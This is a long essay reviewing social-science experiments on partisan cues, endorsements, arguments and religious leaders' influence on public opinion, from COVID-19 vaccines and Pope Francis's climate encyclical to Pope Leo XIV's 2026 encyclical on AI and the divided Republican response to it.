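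In Kazakhstan, endorsements had opposite effects at different times. During the pandemic, an endorsement by religious leaders reduced hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines by 7.4 points. The same experiment found little effect in most of the other four countries it covered. In March 2025, Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues (2026), in *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, asked 1,420 Kazakh parents about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Endorsements by the president, the country's highest Muslim authority and its chief public health doctor each lowered intentions to vaccinate by 6 to 7 points, from 76%.

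The fall in Kazakhstan came mostly from non-Muslims, who reacted against all three endorsers, not just the Muslim leader. Karpa and colleagues blame low trust in institutions and resentment of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Timing may also have mattered, but the two experiments concerned different vaccines.

Endorsements can also have no effect. In the first survey for *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines*, none of the endorsers changed willingness to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Hesitancy was already very low, so endorsements could not have reduced it much.

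### Guidance, requirements and information

After the poor results for endorsements, Baxter-King and colleagues tested other messages. In June 2021, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that only unvaccinated people wear masks in indoor public places. By September, after a surge in cases, it was recommending masks for everyone. In both months the researchers surveyed about 30,000 adults on what the rule should be. For half of them, the answer that matched current CDC policy began with "Following CDC recommendations".

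| Message | Who was asked | Share without the message | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC recommends masks for the unvaccinated only | All adults | 24% | **+6.0** |
| CDC recommends masks for everyone | All adults | 68% | **+1.5** |
| Restaurant requires proof of vaccination | Unvaccinated adults | 15% | **+6.0** |
| Sports venue requires proof | Unvaccinated adults | 18% | **+5.4** |
| Trip requires proof | Unvaccinated adults | 23% | **+7.2** |
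| Concert requires proof | Unvaccinated adults | 19% | +0.1 |
| Figures on how contagious the Delta variant is | Unvaccinated adults | 20% | −1.0 |
| Doctor stresses how contagious Delta is | Unvaccinated adults | 28% | +1.6 |
| Winter surge and booster facts | Vaccinated adults without the new booster | 56% | **+8.3** |
| The same facts, about boosters for children | Parents of vaccinated children | 60% | **+16.2** |
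| The same facts, about a child's first vaccination | Parents of unvaccinated children | 39% | +5.7 |

The CDC's name moved both parties in the same direction by similar amounts, a pattern called persuasion in parallel. In June, support rose by about 5 points among both strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The samples were large enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the parties' responses.

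Naming the CDC is itself a kind of endorsement, so this result, together with Fauci's in October 2020, suggests that endorsements are most likely to divide people when they come from party politicians. However, some respondents may have picked the CDC's answer because it was marked as official, without changing their minds about masks.

The vaccination requirements partly test whether pressure provokes reactance. Respondents imagined an outing that either did or did not require proof of vaccination, and said whether they would get vaccinated and go. Requirements should provoke more reactance than recommendations, but three of the four requirements raised average willingness and none lowered it. They also gave people a practical reason to get vaccinated, which could have hidden some resentment. The sports venue's requirement raised willingness by 13 points among Democrats and not at all among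 Republicans, so requirements did not always affect the two parties alike.

Factual information had no effect on unvaccinated adults in September 2021, whether it came from a friend, a doctor or the CDC. It worked a year later, when people read that doctors expected another winter surge and that vaccines and boosters gave the best protection. But the successes were among people who had already accepted vaccination for themselves or their children. Politicians' endorsements might also have worked better with that group.

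None of the ten experiments randomly assigned people to either a politician's endorsement or factual information, so they cannot show that information is more persuasive. They do show that information is less likely to divide the parties. None of the five information experiments found a significant difference between the parties, although the two on children were too small to rule out a difference of 10 points.

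### Intentions and actual vaccinations

Baxter-King and colleagues did not publish a plan for their analyses before collecting the data because, they say, their partners in public health needed results quickly. With 41 messages, a couple of effects could look significant by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain Trump's effect among Democrats in October 2020, which was several times its margin of error.

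They also asked about party at the end of the survey, after respondents had seen the endorsement. Reading Trump's name could have led a few wavering Republicans to call themselves independents, which would make the remaining Republicans look more receptive. Few people change their party identification so easily, so this probably accounts for little of the 37-point difference.

A more serious limit is that all ten experiments measured only what people said. A Democrat who answers "very unlikely" after reading Trump's name may be expressing disapproval of him, and may still accept a vaccine when a doctor offers one.

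Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured actual vaccinations instead. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on a YouTube advert made from Fox News clips of Trump recommending the vaccine. They ran the advert in 1,014 counties, randomly selected from those that leaned towards Trump and had low vaccination rates. First doses rose by an estimated 103 per county, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of roughly a dollar each.

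That would be very cheap, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. The effect was also larger in the counties that supported Trump less strongly, which is odd if loyalty to him caused it. The trial tested the endorsement only on the leader's own side, and none of these studies tested whether an endorsement from the other party reduces actual vaccinations.

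### When a scientific journal endorses a politician

An endorsement can also change how people see the endorser. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected trust in the journal's scientific advice.

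The preregistered experiment had 4,260 American participants and took place in July and August 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot of the article, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was one of the world's most prestigious scientific journals.

Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and social scientists usually call an effect of 0.8 large.) Biden supporters' trust that it was well informed rose by only 0.11, and their trust that it was unbiased did not change significantly. The gap between the two groups on whether *Nature* was well informed became about three and a half times as large.

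Zhang then offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those not told about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who were told, a difference of 14.2 points. The experiment took place during the Delta surge, when people had good reason to want the information. The endorsement did not noticeably change participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

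Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed one. This suggests they were revising their opinion of the journal in response to new information. If the message had only reminded them of their dislike of Biden, their expectations should have made little difference.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists as a whole fell. Zhang did not survey participants again, so it is unclear whether the effects lasted.

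*Nature*'s editors defended endorsing candidates after the study appeared. They accepted that endorsements might not win people over but argued that science must speak out when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2023). The magazine replied that an endorsement is useless if it persuades nobody and reduces trust. The editors could still have a duty to speak out, but the experiment shows that doing so can make it harder to reach the people who most need persuading about vaccines.

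Individual scientists can also lose credibility by expressing political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics, with political posts based on real ones. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The drop was larger among respondents with opposing political views.

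Scientists seem to lose less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by the communication researcher John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility. Alabrese and colleagues note that the exception was a scientist who supported nuclear power.

### How far the vaccine results apply to AI

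The October 2020 experiment is the closest parallel to a president promising that AI is safe. Respondents had no experience of the vaccine and had to decide whose word to trust. Most people are in a similar position when judging whether engineers will keep control of very advanced AI. They know more about AI at work or in their children's schools, where they can weigh a leader's assurance against what they have seen for themselves.

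Getting vaccinated is a personal act, whereas people are usually only asked for their opinion on AI policy. Someone who wrongly trusts a vaccine could suffer for it, so a wary person has a reason to refuse, but a wrong survey answer about AI regulation has no direct consequence for the person who gives it. That could make opinions on AI easier for a leader to shift, but also make those shifts less meaningful. The mask experiments are a better guide to AI policy because participants were asked what the rule should be, and the CDC's recommendation moved both parties together on that question.

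People can refuse a vaccine, but they cannot opt out of the wider effects of AI. Someone who distrusts a president's assurance about AI might avoid chatbots, demand stricter laws or do nothing. The vaccine experiments therefore give some reason to expect distrust, but they do not show how it would affect support for regulation.

These experiments tested only endorsements of vaccination, not politicians' warnings that the vaccine was dangerous. So the results are more relevant to leaders who call AI safe than to those who call it a threat, and they cannot show whether a Democrat's warning about AI would make Republicans less worried.

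It may also be harder to find an AI expert whom both parties trust, as they did Fauci in October 2020. Experts disagree about the most serious AI risks, and no agency has the role in AI that the CDC has in public health. According to a Pew survey from January 2026 cited in *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Still, a message can persuade Democrats and Republicans similarly even when they differ in trust. The booster message in late 2022, which cited doctors and the CDC, worked about equally well among Democratic and Republican adults.

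That message also warned of a winter surge like the one people had lived through the year before. Warnings about job losses or AI-enabled fraud can likewise cite cases that people recognise, but there is no such case for human extinction.

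## How far arguments persuade when a leader takes the opposite side

On the pessimistic view, people simply adopt their party leader's position, so once the leader has taken a side, arguments for the other side stop persuading them. If a president called AI safe, for example, supporters would ignore evidence of danger, however good it was.

The usual explanation is that a leader's position triggers party loyalty, which then distorts how people think about everything else they read. Cohen's welfare experiments seem to support this, since students largely ignored a policy's content once they knew their party's position. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* lists similar findings. For example, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber found that people moved towards their party's position after learning how each party's members of Congress had voted.

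These results show that cues are powerful, but they don't show that arguments have stopped working. A leader might move supporters 10 points in one direction while an argument moves them 3 points back. To test whether arguments stop working when a leader takes the opposite side, researchers have to measure an argument's effect both among people who have just read the leader's position and among people who have not.

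### Arguments against Trump's and Biden's positions

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) did this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages, and the leader was Donald Trump for Republicans and Joe Biden for Democrats. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* In September 2021, more than 5,000 people who had voted for their party's candidate in 2020 each gave their opinion on five of the issues, which included the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports. Before answering, they read one of the following:

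- their leader's position;
- arguments and evidence against that position;
- both;
- neither.

One question was whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report, according to which these techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some also read that Trump supported the techniques.

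The leader's position moved opinion, often more than the arguments did. The arguments also moved opinion, by a similar amount whether or not people had just read that their leader disagreed. This held across issues, demographic groups and types of leader cue. The researchers had expected the leader's position to make people less receptive to the arguments.

An invented example shows how a cue can shift opinion without changing an argument's effect. The figures are average support, on a scale of 1 to 7, for a policy that the leader favours.

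| What people read | Average support |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 |
| Leader's position | 5.0 |
| Argument against the policy | 4.2 |
| Both, if the argument keeps its full effect | 4.7 |
| Both, if the pessimistic claim is right | 5.0 |

The argument lowers support for the policy by 0.3 among people who have not read the leader's position (from 4.5 to 4.2). If it keeps its full effect, it also lowers support by 0.3 among people who have (from 5.0 to 4.7). Their support is still higher than the 4.5 among people who read nothing, but this doesn't mean the leader cancelled out the argument, because without the argument their support would have been 5.0.

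The same numbers also show that the argument does not weaken the leader's influence. The leader's position raises support by 0.5 both without the argument (from 4.5 to 5.0) and with it (from 4.2 to 4.7). This follows arithmetically in any experiment with these four groups if the cue does not change the argument's effect.

So a finding that seems to support the pessimistic claim may be the same result described another way. In one national survey experiment, Republicans read that Trump supported a policy that went against their party's usual position, and Democrats read the same about Barack Obama. Some also read strong reasons to oppose the policy, but these hardly reduced how far either group followed its leader. The reasons did lower support among conservative Republicans who had not read Trump's view, so they were strong enough to have an effect.

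The same experiment tested whether opposition from within the party weakens a leader's influence. Republicans followed Trump just as much when they read that other Republican politicians disagreed with him. Democrats followed Obama less when other Democratic politicians disagreed with him, but his support still had a considerable effect on them.

Tappin and McKay found that information sometimes weakens the effect of cues, perhaps because people learn from it what an unfamiliar policy does. Most people already understand the death penalty, so an argument about it gives them another reason to weigh but does not replace the cue.

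### How much the result can bear

Small experiments can't test the pessimistic claim well, because they have to compare two effects, each with its own sampling error. If the effect of an argument has a margin of error of 3 points in each group, the difference between the two effects has a margin of more than 4. Tappin and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting about 25,000 answers. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and got the same results, which also held in several further checks.

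The researchers' explanation of why cues work is less certain. According to the MIT press release *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), they concluded that cues influence people because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. The results fit that view, since a leader's position and an argument could each multiply the odds by its own factor, like the separate pieces of evidence in the earlier Bayesian examples. But loyalty could produce the same pattern. A devoted supporter might rate every policy the leader favours half a point higher, and still rate it lower after reading a good argument against it. The experiment is strong evidence that loyalty does not usually block arguments, but it doesn't show whether loyalty is why people follow the leader.

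According to the press release, the leaders' positions also came without the justifications that partisan media often supply. Outside a survey, a Trump voter might read about the Senate report and then hear a television host dismiss it. Many people would never see the report. The survey showed participants the argument just before they answered, so the results measure how people respond to arguments they read, not how often they encounter them.

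### Policy details and divided parties

John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reports two experiments in which people read descriptions of policies as well as cues about where party politicians stood. The descriptions affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did. Bullock also measured how much people thought about the policies and found no sign that the cues made them think less. He added that people rarely see even a modest description of a policy, so their opinions in everyday life may depend much more on cues.

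Cues were often stronger than arguments in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, but this does not contradict Bullock, because the relative strength of the two depends on what researchers compare. Learning that a welfare programme is very generous rather than very strict could easily matter more than a short argument about an issue people have heard debated for years.

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, is harder to reconcile with the optimistic results. The researchers ran survey experiments on oil and gas drilling and on immigration. Participants read arguments on both sides, some strong and some weak. Some also read where the parties stood, and were told either that the parties were not very far apart, with members on both sides of the issue, or that they were far apart and internally united.

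When the parties were not far apart, people tended to favour the side with the stronger argument, even if their own party opposed it. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing people who read an argument with people who did not, whereas Druckman and colleagues compared strong arguments with weak ones, while people could see both sides. Both sets of results could be right, because a person could be moved a little by any argument against their party's position and still give a strong one no more weight than a weak one.

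But I don't think this removes the conflict entirely. American parties were already very far apart in 2021, and Tappin's participants knew it. Yet the arguments worked about as well on people who had just read their leader's view as on everyone else. If polarisation alone made people ignore substance, the arguments should have had little effect on people who had just read that view.

How far an argument persuades people may depend on whether they have party conflict in mind when they read it. A passage about how far apart the parties are stresses that conflict in a way that a sentence about Trump's position on tariffs doesn't. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* tested a related idea by altering how people felt about the parties and then giving them information in a civil or uncivil form. The evidence still changed minds, but less so when the context was hostile.

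Tappin and colleagues covered 24 issues and Druckman and colleagues only two, so the larger study is the better guide to what usually happens. But the smaller study gives good reason to expect exceptions, particularly when a news story presents an issue as a fight between the parties.

### Separating the speech from the speaker

Tappin and colleagues tested arguments that a person's own party leader disagreed with, but not arguments made by the other party's leader, which people might reject because of who is speaking. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst hired an actor to separate the effect of a speech from the effect of the speaker in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (2023).

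The researchers used two televised speeches on immigration, one by Obama from 2014 and one by Trump from 2019. Each president had proposed both protections for immigrants and tougher enforcement, so the researchers could cut a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant extract from each speech. An actor recorded all four extracts. Listeners heard either the president, whom the survey named, or the actor reading "an excerpt of a presidential speech". A comparison group heard nothing.

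The experiment had 13,099 participants (7,125 Democrats and 5,974 Republicans) and ran from October 16 to November 10, 2020, around the presidential election. Participants then answered questions about immigrants and immigration policy, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. To check whether a president's voice alone affected these views, some participants instead heard Obama or Trump give the traditional humorous turkey-pardon speech before Thanksgiving. These speeches had no detectable effect.

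The president's speeches moved listeners' views by about 2 to 8% in the direction of the speech, and the change was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of speech and listener's party. The actor's versions moved views by 2 to 5%, also significantly in seven of the eight, so in nearly all cases the words alone accounted for most of the effect. The researchers find this striking because the speeches were emotional and contained no supporting evidence, though the extracts did include some figures, such as Obama's claim that deportations of criminals had risen by 80%.

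Knowing who was speaking clearly added to a speech's effect only when a president went against his party's usual position and the listener belonged to that party. Trump's pro-immigrant speech changed Republicans' views by 6.9%, and about 60% of that change came from knowing that Trump was speaking. Obama's anti-immigrant speech changed Democrats' views by 7.6%, and 44% of that change came from knowing that Obama was speaking. These speeches narrowed the gap between the parties' views by about 30%. Roughly half of that narrowing was due to the leaders and the rest to their words.

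Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a formula from probability theory. Suppose someone hears a speech without knowing who gave it, and then learns who the speaker was. Their belief changes by

(1 − probability they had given to that speaker) × (belief if that speaker gave it − belief if someone else did).

The left bracket is how surprising the speaker is, and the right bracket is how much more convincing the speech is from that person than from anyone else. Suppose a Republican hears a pro-immigrant speech and thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump gave it. They would put the probability that immigration is good for the country at 0.70 if Trump gave the speech and 0.55 if another president did. Learning that it was Trump raises their belief by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. If they had already been 90% sure it was Trump, it would rise by only 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015.

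The guesses of people who heard the actor fit this explanation. These listeners most often misidentified who gave Trump's pro-immigrant speech and Obama's anti-immigrant one, the speeches where the speaker mattered.

The formula is also a reason to be cautious about the cases where the speaker made no clear difference. Many Democrats who heard the actor read Trump's anti-immigrant speech probably guessed that Trump had given it. If they discounted the speech for that reason, they would have discounted both versions, and comparing Trump with the actor would not show that discounting.

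Comparing Trump's own recording with no recording avoids this problem. Democrats who heard Trump argue for tougher enforcement became more anti-immigrant than Democrats who heard nothing. So an out-party leader persuaded them on an issue that strongly divides the parties, at the height of an election campaign. Republicans who heard Obama argue for immigrants also moved towards his position. Only Trump's pro-immigrant speech to Democrats, most of whom already favoured immigrants, had no significant effect.

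These results look very different from Nicholson's, in which the other candidate's name was enough to lower support. People in his experiment learned only who supported a policy, while people here heard several paragraphs of reasons and appeals. A speech may persuade people enough to outweigh their dislike of the speaker, whereas a bare endorsement gives them little to respond to but the name. This experiment used only one leader from each party and measured views immediately, so it can't show whether other politicians would have the same effect or how long it would last.

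### Doubts about a leader's motives

People may also stop following their own leaders if they suspect that someone has bought those leaders' support. Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, tested this by giving Americans news reports about policy proposals. One proposal would have moved air traffic control from a federal agency to a private non-profit, and others would have changed state taxes. Some people read a report without the parties' positions. Others read that their own party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. A further group read the same positions and a paragraph suggesting that lobbying or campaign donations explained their party's support.

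In the first three experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, the party positions raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The suggestion of lobbying or donations roughly halved this effect. In a fourth experiment, with 1,027 people in September 2020, the reduction was not significant, as the party positions raised support by 12 points alone and by 10 points with the suggestion. When Robison combined all four experiments, the effects were about 8 points alone and 4 points with the suggestion.

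Robison suggests that the fourth result may differ because it came during a presidential campaign, when people were more eager to defend their side, and after months of debate about taxes. This is plausible but untested. If he is right, doubts about motives would have the least influence when party competition is strongest.

Lobbying by a friendly group reduced a party's influence on its own supporters. Republicans generally trust companies more than Democrats do, but the Republican Party's influence on them fell by 12 points when companies had lobbied it. The Democratic Party's influence on Democrats fell by 5 points when labour unions had lobbied it. If people followed their party only because they expected its policies to suit them, support from a traditional ally should have made them less suspicious.

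People who read about donations were also almost as optimistic about the tax change's economic effects as people who read only the parties' positions, so they seem to have withheld some support because they disliked how the party had reached its decision. Robison argues that people are generally willing to cooperate with leaders but watch for signs that leaders are serving themselves. People generally followed the party more when they read that it had consulted experts and the public.

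Critics could easily raise similar doubts about a party's position on AI, since AI companies also lobby politicians. Robison's results suggest that such doubts could weaken the party's influence on its own supporters, but the experiments did not measure whether they would also make those supporters more receptive to the other side's arguments. Robison did not test the other party's supporters, but expected them to change little because they already had a reason to oppose the proposal. The third experiment also included a fairly small group of independents, who responded neither to the party positions nor to the suggestion of lobbying or donations.

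### Disagreement from an ally

People expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, discussed earlier, tested what happens when either expectation is wrong. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then discussed it with an AI chatbot over up to four exchanges. The chatbot took on the identity of a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

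The researchers measured, on a 100-point scale, how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from the other party and agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from their own party and disagreed with them. In the second case, the gap was smaller mainly because people felt colder towards their own party.

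Like the agreeing opponent, the disagreeing ally did not make people's own positions noticeably more moderate or more extreme. This is surprising, since people had less reason to distrust an ally than an opponent. The participants may have been especially hard to persuade, because they had picked an issue they cared about and just committed to a position in writing. The chatbot's instructions also gave it a party and a stance, whereas Tappin and colleagues used prepared messages with arguments and evidence.

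People were less satisfied after the surprising conversations and less willing to discuss politics again with members of their partner's party. On five-point scales, people who talked to a disagreeing ally scored 0.80 points lower on satisfaction and 0.23 lower on willingness than people who talked to an agreeing ally. Those who talked to an agreeing opponent scored 0.28 and 0.63 lower. But surprise doesn't explain most of the reluctance to talk to opponents again, since people whose opponent disagreed with them, as they would have expected, scored 0.82 lower on willingness.

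About 73% of participants correctly identified the chatbot's position. The effects on polarisation were somewhat larger among them, so the main estimates may be too low. But when the researchers surveyed 1,627 participants again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still thought their party's members were further from their own view on the issue.

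## Religious leaders as sources of cues on climate change and AI

Many Americans belong to both a party and a church, and hear leaders of both talk about public policy. When those leaders agree, it is hard to tell which one a believer is following. When they disagree, the believer hears an ally take the other side, much as people did with the disagreeing chatbot from their own party. But a Catholic may have trusted popes since childhood, longer than anyone has trusted a chatbot.

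### When a church and a party disagree

People can tell from a party leader's endorsement which political side a policy comes from. They can tell less from a pope's endorsement, because his views do not match either American party's. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* that Republicans generally agreed with Pope Francis about abortion and same-sex marriage, while Democrats agreed with him about immigration and the death penalty.

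Believers can also limit a religious leader's authority to certain subjects. In 2015 Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president as a Republican, said he did not get economic policy from his pope. Rick Santorum, another Catholic Republican, thought the church should leave science to scientists. Both could disagree with Francis about climate change without calling him a bad pope. A party leader's followers can't exclude policy from their leader's authority so easily, because policy is a party leader's main business.

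Political scientists use the term cross-pressure for the pull of two loyalties in opposite directions. Someone under cross-pressure may move towards the church's position, ignore it, or decide that the religious leader is not credible on the subject. Li and colleagues see the last response as a way to relieve the discomfort of disagreeing with a respected figure, but it can also be a reasonable inference.

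Suppose two Catholics both think there is a 0.7 probability that the pope is a reliable guide to climate change. A reliable pope would call it a serious danger with probability 0.9 if it is one and 0.1 if it is not. An unreliable pope would do so with probability 0.5 either way. One Catholic starts out doubtful about the danger and the other worried. The pope then says the danger is serious.

| | Belief that the danger is serious | Belief that the pope is reliable |
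|---|---|---|
| Doubtful Catholic | 0.10 → 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.46 |
| Worried Catholic | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |

The doubtful Catholic gave the pope's statement a total probability of 0.276. Of that, 0.078 comes from cases where the danger is real and 0.126 from cases where the pope is reliable. Dividing each by 0.276 gives the Catholic's new beliefs, which are 0.28 that the danger is real and 0.46 that the pope is reliable.

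The two Catholics used to agree about the pope and now disagree, but their views of the danger are closer than before. So a fall in a leader's credibility does not show that the message failed. Backlash on the issue itself would mean that the doubtful Catholic became less worried. Inference alone could produce this only if that Catholic treated the pope's claims as evidence that the opposite is true, as with the hostile party leader in the earlier example. A study of a religious cue therefore has to measure views of the issue and views of the leader separately.

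### Conservatives and Pope Francis's climate encyclical

Pope Francis released the encyclical *Laudato Si'*, an open letter setting out church teaching, on June 18, 2015. In it he accepted the scientific consensus that people are changing the climate, stressed the harm to the poor and called action a moral duty. Before the release, 62% of Catholic Democrats in the United States but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed in human-caused climate change. Several research groups tested for a "Francis effect", in which conservatives, especially conservative Catholics, would become more concerned about climate change.

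Li and colleagues interviewed 2,755 adults by phone, including 711 from an extra sample of Catholics. They interviewed about half before the release and the rest in the two weeks after it. To measure concern, they combined answers about how serious climate change is, whether people cause it and whether most scientists believe in it.

The surveys took place before and after the encyclical's release, but the researchers mainly compared people who had heard of it with people who had not. They counted as aware the 29% of later respondents who had heard of it and the 16% of earlier respondents who had heard that it was coming.

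Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not. Conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not, so average concern was almost the same whether or not people had heard of it. The pattern was similar for Catholics and non-Catholics, and also appeared when people were asked whether climate change would hurt the poor most.

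The differences were small. The standardised coefficient for the interaction between awareness and politics was −0.11, so it accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in concern. Use of conservative news media was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.29.

The researchers also asked how credible Francis was when he spoke about a moral duty to address climate change. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated him as less credible than those who had not, and liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him as more credible. Li and colleagues attribute this to cross-pressure. But non-Catholic conservatives, who had no religious loyalty to the pope, also rated him as less credible if they had heard of the encyclical. The signs of the coefficients suggest that the pattern was weaker among Catholics than among everyone else, so being Catholic seems to have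 softened the reaction to Francis.

None of this shows that the encyclical caused the differences. Conservatives who strongly rejected climate policy may have been more likely to hear about the encyclical, for example from radio hosts who attacked it. To check, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed before and after the release. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. People's level of concern mostly changed very little between interviews.

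These repeat interviews also showed Francis losing credibility among conservatives, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their opinion of him. Most conservatives, then, probably ignored the pope's message about climate change, and some came to see him as a less credible source. The evidence that they moved away from his position is weaker. With only 175 newly aware people, the study could have missed a modest backlash or gain.

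Another analysis also emphasised credibility. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), Asheley Landrum and colleagues concluded that people accepted or rejected the encyclical's messages depending on how credible they found Francis, and that ideology helped to determine how credible they found him. Their data came from the center's before-and-after panel, and some of the center's researchers also worked on the study by Li and colleagues, so the two studies may not be independent evidence. People's views on climate change may also affect how credible they find the pope, as in the example of the two Catholics.

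The response to the encyclical may have changed after the first few weeks. Li and colleagues cite research in which American Catholics' concern about climate change appeared to rise by the time Francis visited the United States, about four months after the encyclical. They suggest that news coverage may have become less contentious by then. In the polls collected in Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), Francis's popularity among Catholics fell from 86% in June 2015 to 81% that October, but was back up to 87% by January 2017.

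Few American Catholics heard about the encyclical in church. In a July 2015 survey, 40% knew about it, and 23% of those (about 9% of all American Catholics) had heard about it at Mass. Most of the others who knew about it presumably learned of it from the news, where they may have seen the pope's message alongside political attacks on it.

In *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, Jacobs describes an experiment in which briefly seeing a photograph of Francis made people more likely to view climate change as a moral issue. The experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of people who follow different news, because it separates the pope's influence from that of the coverage. However, the photograph only reminded people of Francis and did not tell them his position on climate change. People can also come to see an issue as moral without worrying about it more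 or wanting a different policy.

### What Pope Leo asked for on AI

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, is the first pope from the United States. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on May 25, 2026, is devoted to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares this with what Francis did on climate change. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican.

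Leo does not oppose the use of AI. According to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), he welcomes technology that relieves suffering but wants the world to "disarm" AI, which he compares to nuclear disarmament. He warns about automated warfare, "digital slavery" and prejudiced algorithms in health care, employment and security. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* reports that he also asks governments for strong laws and independent oversight. Most of the harms in this coverage come from how people use AI, so a Catholic can take them seriously without worrying that AI systems will escape human control.

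The encyclical never mentions President Trump, but its recommendations contrast with his administration's embrace of the technology industry (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). Republican leaders had twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Trump had then told officials to propose a national framework that would place only a minimal burden on companies. The contrast was not complete, since Trump soon signed an order asking companies to give the government access to some models that might threaten security. Anthony Granado, a senior official at the US bishops' conference, saw the order as a turning point. But in October, *Washington Letter* (Scanlon, 2026) still described Trump as pressing for rapid development while Leo said that people should take safety concerns seriously.

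### A divided Republican response

Republicans were divided in their response to Leo. Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic convert and former venture capitalist, called what he had read of the encyclical "profound". The Straits Times' *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* also reports him saying that the church was the best institution to provide moral leadership on AI. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, dismissed the pope's warnings as "editorializing". The newsletter Letters from Leo's *‘The Grand Humbling’* lists other critics, including the investor and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks and the Catholic broadcaster Raymond Arroyo.

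Vance's praise could affect how Republicans react. In 2015 prominent Catholic Republicans told voters they could disregard the pope on climate change, and most of their party already agreed with them. In May 2026 Republican leaders had no agreed position on the encyclical. If party leaders' attacks helped to polarise the public response to Francis, their mixed reaction to the encyclical should do less to polarise the response to Leo. But Vance praised the church's moral leadership without backing any particular rule for AI companies, so a listener could easily admire the encyclical and still oppose regulation.

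Some of Leo's new admirers may have made him look more partisan. Fortune (2026) describes enthusiasm among non-Catholics, including a post from a popular Instagram account with a caption that began "Love my woke pope". For a Republican who had not heard of the encyclical, that caption could serve as an out-group cue. Three months later, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman had also endorsed the encyclical, according to McLellan's (2026) *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*.

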